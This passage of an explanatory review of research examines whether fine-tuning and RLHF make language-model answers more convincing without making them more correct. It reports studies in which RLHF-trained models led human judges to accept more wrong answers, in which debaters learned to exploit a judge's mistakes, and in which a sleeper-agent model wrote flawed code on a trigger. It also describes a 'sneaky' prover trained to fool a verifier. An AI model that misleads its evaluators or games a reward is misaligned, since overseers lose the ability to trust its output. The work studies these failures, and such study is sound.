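Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models they tested solved more than 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. For a smaller model, the best score they could reach from the pretrained weights required about 6.2 gigabytes. Short programs could therefore bring out much of the ability, but the rest required much longer programs or was out of reach.

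*Superficial* is a slightly misleading word for what the short programs did, since they produced many more correct answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes an example in which researchers retrained only the last layer of the pretrained Llama 2, which turns the network's final activations into probabilities for the next token. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the fully fine-tuned version.

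One problem asked for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The three versions answered as follows:

- The base model added the three prices and got $203.
- The restyled model multiplied each price by its quantity, correctly getting $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894.
- The fully fine-tuned model did the same multiplications and got the right total, $694.

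Restyling made the model set out its work one item at a time, and this layout led it to do most of the calculation correctly. Getting the sum right still required deeper changes.

The hypothesis was still the dominant view of fine-tuning, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). The evidence favours a weaker version, in which fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining but can also add facts and skills.

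### When a style is also a way of reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning uses each step as input for the next, so changing how it writes can change what it computes. This makes style and correctness harder to separate in reasoning models.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These solutions include checks, reconsidered steps and abandoned attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Imitation made this model much more accurate, unlike the models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

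To find out what the model was learning, the researchers took a smaller set of 4,618 solutions generated by another reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
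| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

Wrong answers in the training data did little harm, but shuffling or deleting steps wiped out the gain. With 67% of the steps deleted, the model used phrases such as "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet it scored slightly lower than it had with no training. It had picked up the sound of careful reasoning without the benefit. (Small differences in the table mean little, since the AIME has only 30 problems.)

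The paper's subtitle, "structure, not content, is what matters", goes too far, because content mattered a great deal once every digit was random. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that a solution with a wrong final answer may also be right in most of its steps. It found that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could improve reasoning more than correct solutions written by people, partly because the model-written ones were closer to what the model would have written itself.

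In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) reports that networks trained from scratch on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as networks trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. This is hard to reconcile with the damage that shuffling did to the Qwen model. The networks and tasks were very different, though, and Valmeekam's tasks were formal problems that a solver could check.

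The explanations that best train a model can be hard for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned models on four kinds of explanation to answer questions about overlapping dates. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate models. But when 100 people each rated one kind of explanation, R1's reasoning averaged 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability, the lowest of the four, and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. The participants rated the reasoning and did not decide whether to accept an answer, so the study doesn't show that correct answers failed to convince them.

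Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, used this dependence on style to defend against copying. They steered a teacher model's activations to change the style of its worked answers while largely preserving its accuracy, aiming to make the answers less useful to a competitor who trains on them. On school mathematics, three of the four student models lost between 9% and just over 11% of their accuracy, and the strongest lost 6% to 7%. In one style, the teacher worked on an irrelevant problem before returning to the real one. This cut one student's accuracy by as much as 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in this style than in any of the others.

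"Style" is a broad term here because it includes digressions, which change what an answer contains as well as how it sounds. The defence also failed when a competitor had another model rewrite the answers in plain prose. Still, the students' accuracy depended on more than the correctness of the teacher's answers.

These results suggest that imitation can teach a model an expert's register or an expert's procedure. The ChatGPT imitators learned only the register, and their answers became no more accurate. The Qwen model learned to try an approach, check it and start again if necessary. Register and procedure both make an answer look more expert, but only the procedure gives the model a way to find its own mistakes.

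### Whether a skill survives a change of manner

If a model's manner is independent of its skills, a skill it learned in one manner should still work in another. A 2026 experiment tested this by teaching models two tasks at once in opposite manners, such as hedged answers for one task and confident answers for the other. The researchers then swapped the manners and measured how much accuracy the models lost.

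The experiments used three pairs of styles: bold or plain text, a hedging or confident tone, and answers with or without written reasoning. The tasks were news questions from 2024, chess puzzles and a lookup exercise in which the model had to find two numbers in a table, subtract one from the other and look up the result in a second table. The instructions left out the subtraction, so the model had to learn it from the examples.

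On the news questions and the lookups, skills carried over almost completely between bold and plain text and between hedged and confident answers. A model that had learned to answer tentatively could answer just as accurately with confidence. But as training went on, a model trained to reason before answering news questions lost more and more of its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. It seems to have come to rely on the extra text, even though the questions hardly called for reasoning.

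Skills carried over less well in chess, even when only the tone or the formatting changed. For most of the training, the model improved in both styles, though more slowly in the one it was not trained on. After about 5,000 training steps, its accuracy in that style began to fall. The network had apparently tied some of its skill to a feature of the examples that is irrelevant to chess, such as bold type.

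The researchers caution that the tasks were artificial and that chess differs from the others in answer length as well as difficulty. The models often ignored requests to use the style they had not practised. Results were discarded once compliance fell below 50%, which left almost no data on chess with and without reasoning. The researchers trained the models only by fine-tuning on examples, whereas developers now teach many difficult skills by reinforcement learning.

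The most important result here is that, on simple tasks, a prompt could change how confident the model sounded without affecting its accuracy. A reader could therefore learn nothing about such a model's knowledge from its tone.

### Side effects of asking for a style

Prompts are less precise at changing one stylistic quality without affecting the others. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to answer in each of 12 styles, including concise, friendly and expert. One of the three, the small Qwen3-8B, also judged whether a styled answer or a neutral one showed more of a given quality. A score of 50% would mean the request had no effect on that quality.

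Answers by models told to be concise seemed more expert than neutral answers in only 25.6% of comparisons, and more helpful in only 23.2%. In tests with Llama 3, asking for both concision and expertise produced answers that seemed more expert than neutral ones in 70.9% of comparisons, but more concise in only 48.2%. Asking for expertise alone gave 70.9% and 47.9%, so adding the request for concision had almost no effect.

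Length probably explains much of this, because requests for expertise also produced longer answers. The judge may have treated length as a sign of expertise, as people sometimes do. Cho and colleagues were studying style and did not measure whether the shorter answers were less correct. If they weren't, a single word in the prompt made equally correct answers look less expert.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models to write arguments at five levels of persuasiveness and had GPT-4.1 rank them. The correlation between the requested level and the ranking was 0.81 for a Llama model, 0.98 for a Gemma model and 0.96 for a Qwen model. When the prompt also set a level of humour, which varied at random, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.76 and 0.81. Models can therefore adjust how persuasive their arguments sound, but weaker models lose much of that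 control when they have to control a second quality too.

Both studies count against the idea that a network has a single capability for sounding convincing and a separate one for being correct, because sounding convincing involves several qualities, some of which interfere with one another.

### A crossing between approval and correctness

In the ChatGPT experiments, a larger base model raised both approval and correctness, whereas training on conversations raised approval and left correctness flat or lower. This shows that the two are separable in training, at least for these models and judges. But a single ability could still explain these results if satisfying crowd workers takes less of it than matching an answer key, and if the lower scores came from the format of the tests.

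Raghavendra and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-3 whose results are harder to explain that way. The mathematics copy solved about three times as many problems as the chatbot-style copy, yet GPT-4o almost always preferred the chatbot copy's answers. Approval and correctness moved in opposite directions, which should not happen if both depend on a single ability. The problems were school mathematics, so the usual objection, that the better answers were too difficult for the judge to follow, is implausible.

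The crossing disappeared on multi-step factual questions. GPT-4o was choosing the better of two answers, and might have rejected many of the chatbot copy's solutions if it had been told to check them. The crowd workers who compared the imitators with ChatGPT also chose the answer they preferred and didn't have to mark either as right or wrong, so their ratings can't provide a false positive rate.

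## Experiments that reward approval and correctness differently

Wen and colleagues studied RLHF by asking people to mark individual answers from a model as right or wrong, before and after the model was trained, and comparing these judgments with an answer key. The training used an automatic substitute for such judgments.

### Rewarding approval

The reading task came from QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received each question with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It had to choose one and argue for it. Judges could see the whole passage but had only three minutes, and most people would need about fifteen to read it.

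In the programming task, a different 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, small automatic checks (34 per problem on average). Judges had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first observed how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well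 as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
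| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The judges still used the full three minutes on the reading answers after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. A few gullible people can't account for the result, because between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, made more errors after RLHF.

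An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. About half of the reading answers were right, and in that case the error rate is

½(1 − t) + ½f,

where t is the share of right answers that the judges accept and f is the share of wrong answers they accept. Setting this equal to 0.585 gives f − t = 0.17. So after training, the judges accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones, whereas before training they had favoured right answers by about 14 points. These are rough figures, but they suggest that a reader of the trained model's answers would have done better to believe the opposite of whatever seemed convincing.

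Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the errors. They adapted a method that had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, the method did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned to write flawed programs intentionally, while the RLHF model may not have represented internally which of its programs were wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

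### What the model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it. They re-ran the reading task with the general reward and at first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But in each run, the trained model had settled on a single letter, A or B, which it gave about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

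The training code kept only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether this text was enough to settle each question, and it rated the text insufficient for 86% to 88% of them. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

They then made three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of after. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other two changes, accuracy barely exceeded chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement.

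Chandna and colleagues report that even this last run showed no "reward hacking", which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes the result Wen and colleagues reported, in which approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

The original team replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They said they had neither prompted the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and they noted that popular training software often truncates inputs. They still claim the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree. They are right that real raters often can't check. But the paper described its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention the shortened stories or the text withheld from the reward model, so its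 readers couldn't take these into account.

The re-examination that Chandna and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026 covers only part of the original study. They did not repeat the human judgements, the run with the task-specific reward or the programming task. In the programming task, a limit of 384 tokens cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a much milder defect than the one in the reading task. The programming run also produced the largest rise in approval, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole result.

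The human judgments still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. After RLHF, people who had the full passage accepted more of the wrong answers. The re-examination casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such models.

### Why missing facts favour persuasion

In the earlier formula, approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f, c is the share of right answers. A model that can't see the text containing the facts and has to choose between two answers will be right about half the time, so c stays near 0.5. The model can then raise approval only by raising t or f, the approval rates for right and wrong answers, which means arguing more persuasively for whichever answer it chooses.

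A model that has the facts can also raise c, the share of its answers that are correct. Each extra percentage point of correctness adds t − f points of approval, where t and f are the judge's approval rates for correct and incorrect answers, so the gain depends on how well the judge can tell them apart. With the judges' original gap of about 0.14, raising correctness from 50% to 72% would add only 3 points. With a gap of 0.6, it would add 13. The reward model without access to the story probably had a gap close to zero, since it could score answers only by how plausible they sounded.

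Telling the truth therefore becomes the easier way to win approval when the model has the facts and the judge can use them. Chandna and colleagues gave the story back to both the model and the judge at once, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two conditions. The simulated shop described earlier, where only the assistant had the product list, suggests that giving the facts to the model alone is not enough.

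This result is still evidence for convergence. The general reward model was trained on ordinary users' preferences rather than an answer key, and training with it made the model much more accurate. But this was a single run on a task where the evidence fits in the prompt, and nobody has tested whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, became more convincing.

### Rewarding correctness alone

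If approval and correctness depended on one ability, training a model for correctness should also make its answers more convincing. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. They rewarded a model only for reaching the right final answer, regardless of how it explained itself.

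The model's accuracy rose well above its starting level during training, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Hired judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably for the original model, but they became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve consistently, where readers most need to be able to judge correctness.

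Some 75 people gave about 16,000 verdicts across the main human tests. Each judge saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so the fall can't be due only to a change in how often the model was right. The judges might have done better with more than 45 seconds, though more time would hardly help them with text that makes no sense.

Wen and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded their own models for true correctness. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, judges tended to answer that they were unsure, which counted as a failure to approve. (If that run used the same shortened stories, the rise in correctness also suggests that the remaining text left the model something to learn.)

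The model trained for approval convinced more people, while the model trained for correctness was right more often. Together, these results come closer to a double dissociation than either does alone.

The reading task result also has a less interesting explanation. Each answer consists of a choice and an argument, but the reward for correctness depended only on the choice, so nothing in training encouraged the model to argue well. This explanation fits Kirchner and colleagues' experiment less well, because the model is supposed to reach its answer through the worked solution. Even there, the text became unreadable to people while the model could still use it. The judges may have rejected correct solutions because they couldn't follow them, which is the main objection to treating such a crossing as evidence of two abilities.

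### Convincing and easy to check

A solution that people can judge well is not the same thing as a solution that people accept. Kirchner and colleagues use the word *legibility* for how clear and easy to check an output is. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right, and the same judge evaluates both:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 85% |
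| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 80% | 10% |
| Approval | 85% | 47.5% |
| Verdicts that match the answer key | 55% | 87.5% |

Model A is far more convincing, but the judge learns almost nothing by evaluating it. Model B's errors are easy to see, so its approval rate is close to its true accuracy. RLHF that rewards only approval will always favor Model A.

Kirchner and colleagues define the second quality precisely with two conditions from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that something is true.

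- *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

Soundness is the more demanding condition because it covers solutions that a model writes to fool the verifier as well as its unintentional errors. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers look for a high acceptance rate for correct solutions and a low false positive rate under a limited set of attacks.

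### One model in two roles

Kirchner and colleagues trained for legibility by setting up a game between a large prover and a much smaller verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover was one network with two roles, and a passage in the prompt specified which one to play. Both roles earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but the solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role.

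In each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using an answer key and a mixture of solutions from all the provers so far. They then trained a fresh prover against that verifier and added its solutions to the mixture for the next round.

In theory, the prover's reward depends on v, the verifier's score for the solution, and q, which is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 otherwise. Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher v must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium of the right kind exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Real networks have limited computing power, and the reward that worked best in practice broke the first rule by giving the same penalty to every solution with a below-average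 score, even if it fitted the role.

Both roles became more convincing to the verifier within each round. Over successive rounds, the sneaky role took longer to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, so the verifier was becoming harder to fool. The helpful role became more accurate, and by the end people could judge its solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. It never became as accurate as the model trained for correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

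Wrong solutions from later rounds were also harder for people to judge. That result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it, as Kirchner and colleagues note.

In a separate check on the relation between style and truth, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the two roles' solutions apart. It did so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but was close to guessing throughout the last round. Right and wrong solutions had come to look alike, at least to a classifier that could pick up only surface features.

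The same weights could therefore produce convincing solutions that were either right or wrong, depending on the prompt. This is very clear evidence of separability in behaviour. It is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, since a network that can solve the problem may use that ability in both roles. The roles also seem to have interfered with each other. The helpful role lost some accuracy towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing weights caused this.

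The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which they rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score. This is close to ordinary RLHF and directly tests whether approval and correctness converge as the judge improves. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. The prover reached a higher peak accuracy with larger verifiers, and with verifiers that had about a hundredth of its compute, it eventually trained for 8,000 steps without a collapse.

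So a reward for approval alone can keep a model accurate if the judge is good enough, as the convergence argument predicts. But this judge learned from an answer key and from examples of the prover's earlier failures, and a human rater would have neither for a new kind of problem. People didn't find the solutions noticeably easier to judge, although the only human test was the same flawed pilot.

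### Solving and explaining in separate models

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another explained it. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with smaller models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a second model, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the final answer.

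| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so splitting the work barely reduced accuracy. The single model's 22.3% overstates the advantage of splitting the work, because that model had to write its checkable proof without first working through the problem. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. Kirchner and colleagues found a smaller gap, roughly 60% against 80%.

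Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translations. They report that the text became shorter and better organised, but those qualities could also make wrong answers more convincing. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which happens 43% of the time, so whether the translation helps a reader depends on how the wrong solutions look once translated. Kim and Lee's reward accounts for this by penalising the translator for making a wrong answer look better than average to the verifier.

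The experiment shows that one network can solve problems while another explains the solutions, but not that a single network does the two separately. It does make a single shared ability a less plausible explanation of the legibility tax. If solving and explaining were the same skill, a model trained at both should not have fallen so far behind, unless the missing working accounts for the whole gap.

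Kim and Lee's game also has a sneaky translator, which must argue for a wrong answer. They gave it the right answer in advance because, they explain, it would otherwise have had to solve the problem implicitly to avoid the solution. Almost any number picked at random would be wrong, but the sneaky translator also has to be convincing, and the most natural convincing argument leads to the right answer. A model needs to know the right answer to avoid it reliably while staying close to a sound argument. Giving the translator the answer was a design choice rather than a finding, but it fits the suggestion that strong deception depends on knowledge of the facts.

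### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

In all of these experiments, a judge hears from one model at a time. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI, two models argue for opposite answers before the judge. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, making both debaters more persuasive should help the one who is right.

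Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Wen and colleagues later used the human verdicts from this study to fit the task-specific reward. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds about which of two answers was right. The judge couldn't see the story, but a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, a single *consultant* argued for one answer, which was right half the time, while the judge asked questions.

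| Help the judge received | Human judges' accuracy | Model judges' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A lone consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had each one write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model chose the version most likely to win. Nobody used the answer key for this. They then rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If a debater's rating is A points higher when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one, the judge should pick the right answer with probability

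1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

A 100-point advantage for the debater arguing for the correct answer corresponds to a judge accuracy of 64%, and a 200-point advantage to 76%. Khan and colleagues found that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, so judges became more accurate. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, the same kind of selection for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers, and accuracy fell.

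This is good evidence that persuasion can favour the truth under the right conditions. Both setups used the same stories and selected arguments for the judge's approval, but they differed in whether someone had a reason to point out the other side's mistakes. In the earlier calculation, an opponent raises d, the judge's chance of noticing an error, which makes accuracy more useful for winning.

The result also depended on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to know. The models had also been through RLHF, which Khan and colleagues think gives them a tendency towards honesty, so the debates may have favored the correct answer in a way that debates between other models wouldn't.

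Even with debate, correct answers were not always convincing. When human judges reached the wrong verdict, the most common reason was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, often because it had chosen poor quotations even though it had access to the story.

### When debate fails to help

Hiding the story from the judge may have made debate look better than it is, because part of the benefit came from the debaters passing on evidence. In earlier experiments where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one.

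*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps, using programming problems and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed a solution and defended it, then a critic gave its view and was free to agree or disagree. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment, a requirement that had handicapped the lone consultant in earlier studies.

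In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing from the proposer alone. Most of the gain came from catching errors. False positives fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In the other two pairings, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

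Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked much less on its own once a critic was present. This explanation is only a plausible hypothesis, because there were just five pairings and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals.

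*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with people, found a modest benefit from debate. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy and "mirror life". Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic, so that debate had errors to correct.

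Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The comparison supports the idea that truth has an advantage when both sides speak, but more than two in five verdicts were still wrong after the debate. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

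Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% when the researchers gave it no prior belief, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In one set of tests, copies of the same model discussed a question before answering. Minorities that began with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed with panels of different models, so the advantage of a correct answer depends on the listeners as well as the debaters.

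An earlier experiment by the same group separated a model's beliefs from the truth by using questions with no agreed answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral dilemmas and other such questions. The researchers first asked each model for its view several times and in different wordings, and kept only the 145 questions on which all four gave consistent answers. Models won more often when they argued for the view they had given. But when GPT-5 compared opposing arguments by the same model, it preferred those against the model's view, especially for clarity and relevance.

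The first result seems to show that sincerity helps persuasion, but it may instead reflect the many opinions that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared with the debaters, since developers train these models on similar text. Shared opinions are harder to use as an explanation for the second result, in which the arguments that looked better were not the ones that won. That result counts against treating persuasiveness as a single quality.

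Most of these studies selected among a model's arguments or changed its instructions without changing its weights. Training puts more pressure on the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' 2026 review, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

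## What judges and tests show about deployed systems

Most of the training experiments used fairly small models and a single, simple reward. Developers of released models work on both approval and correctness, with much larger budgets, and the public and expert graders judge the results. If convincing and correct answers come from one ability, the models people prefer should also be the ones that are right most often.

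### How votes become rankings

The best-known record of public preferences is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site gives each model a strength, β, so that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which has the same form as the Elo formula used for the debates. A regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

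The votes record only which answer a visitor liked. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators tried to remove the influence of presentation. They added four measures of style to the regression: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each measure they took

z = (s_A − s_B) / (s_A + s_B),

where s_A and s_B are the values for the two answers, and then normalised it. Dividing by the total makes a difference of 20 tokens count for more between short answers (40 against 20 gives 0.33) than between long ones (520 against 500 gives 0.02). The probability that A wins then becomes

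1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each γ measures how much one style feature, such as length, shifts the vote between models of given strengths. The regression can estimate γ because the same model writes long answers to some prompts and short answers to others.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and lists had the next largest, 0.031. If normalising gives each measure a standard deviation of 1, then between two equally strong models, an answer whose relative length is one standard deviation above average would win about 56% of votes. This equals an advantage of about 43 Elo points, enough to move a model several places in a ranking when scores are close.

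| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting the ranking for answer length and formatting moved three models that had shared sixth place to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The leader stayed first, so its position didn't depend on either.

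The adjusted ranking still reflects anything else that earns votes besides those four features, which could be flattery as well as accuracy, so it doesn't rank models by correctness alone. The adjustment can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that writing out the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better, in which case the regression attributes some of the quality to length. Manning's *Style and information*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, argues that style is closely tied to information, and that a model that is more fun to use has real value for its users.

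In April 2025 the site's researchers extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but in the full regression a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.03, against 0.24 for length. Much of the raw advantage may therefore have come from cheerful models also being wordier or better in other ways.

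### Two versions of Llama 4

That same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was not the version Meta had released. LMArena added the released model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

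LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and changed its rules.

The two versions presumably shared much of their training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning for approval than comparing models from different companies would. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version dropped in rank once they adjusted for formatting and tone, so style explains some of the gap. But ranks exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores.

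The released version did reasonably well on tests with answer keys. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The same figure is missing for the experimental version. If that version was also more accurate, the episode would fit a single ability behind both convincing and correct outputs. If it was no more accurate, Meta had raised only approval. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) did measure accuracy, and found that methods that made models more persuasive about politics tended to make them less accurate.

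Developers also use other models as judges, which is cheaper than collecting votes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between how highly these judges rate a model and how well it does on more concrete measures.

### Confident wording

Rankings average over many prompts and voters, so they can't show what an individual reader misses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and language models a set of deliberately flawed answers to rate. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

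A confident tone can also make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, according to the researchers |
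| --- | --- | --- |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
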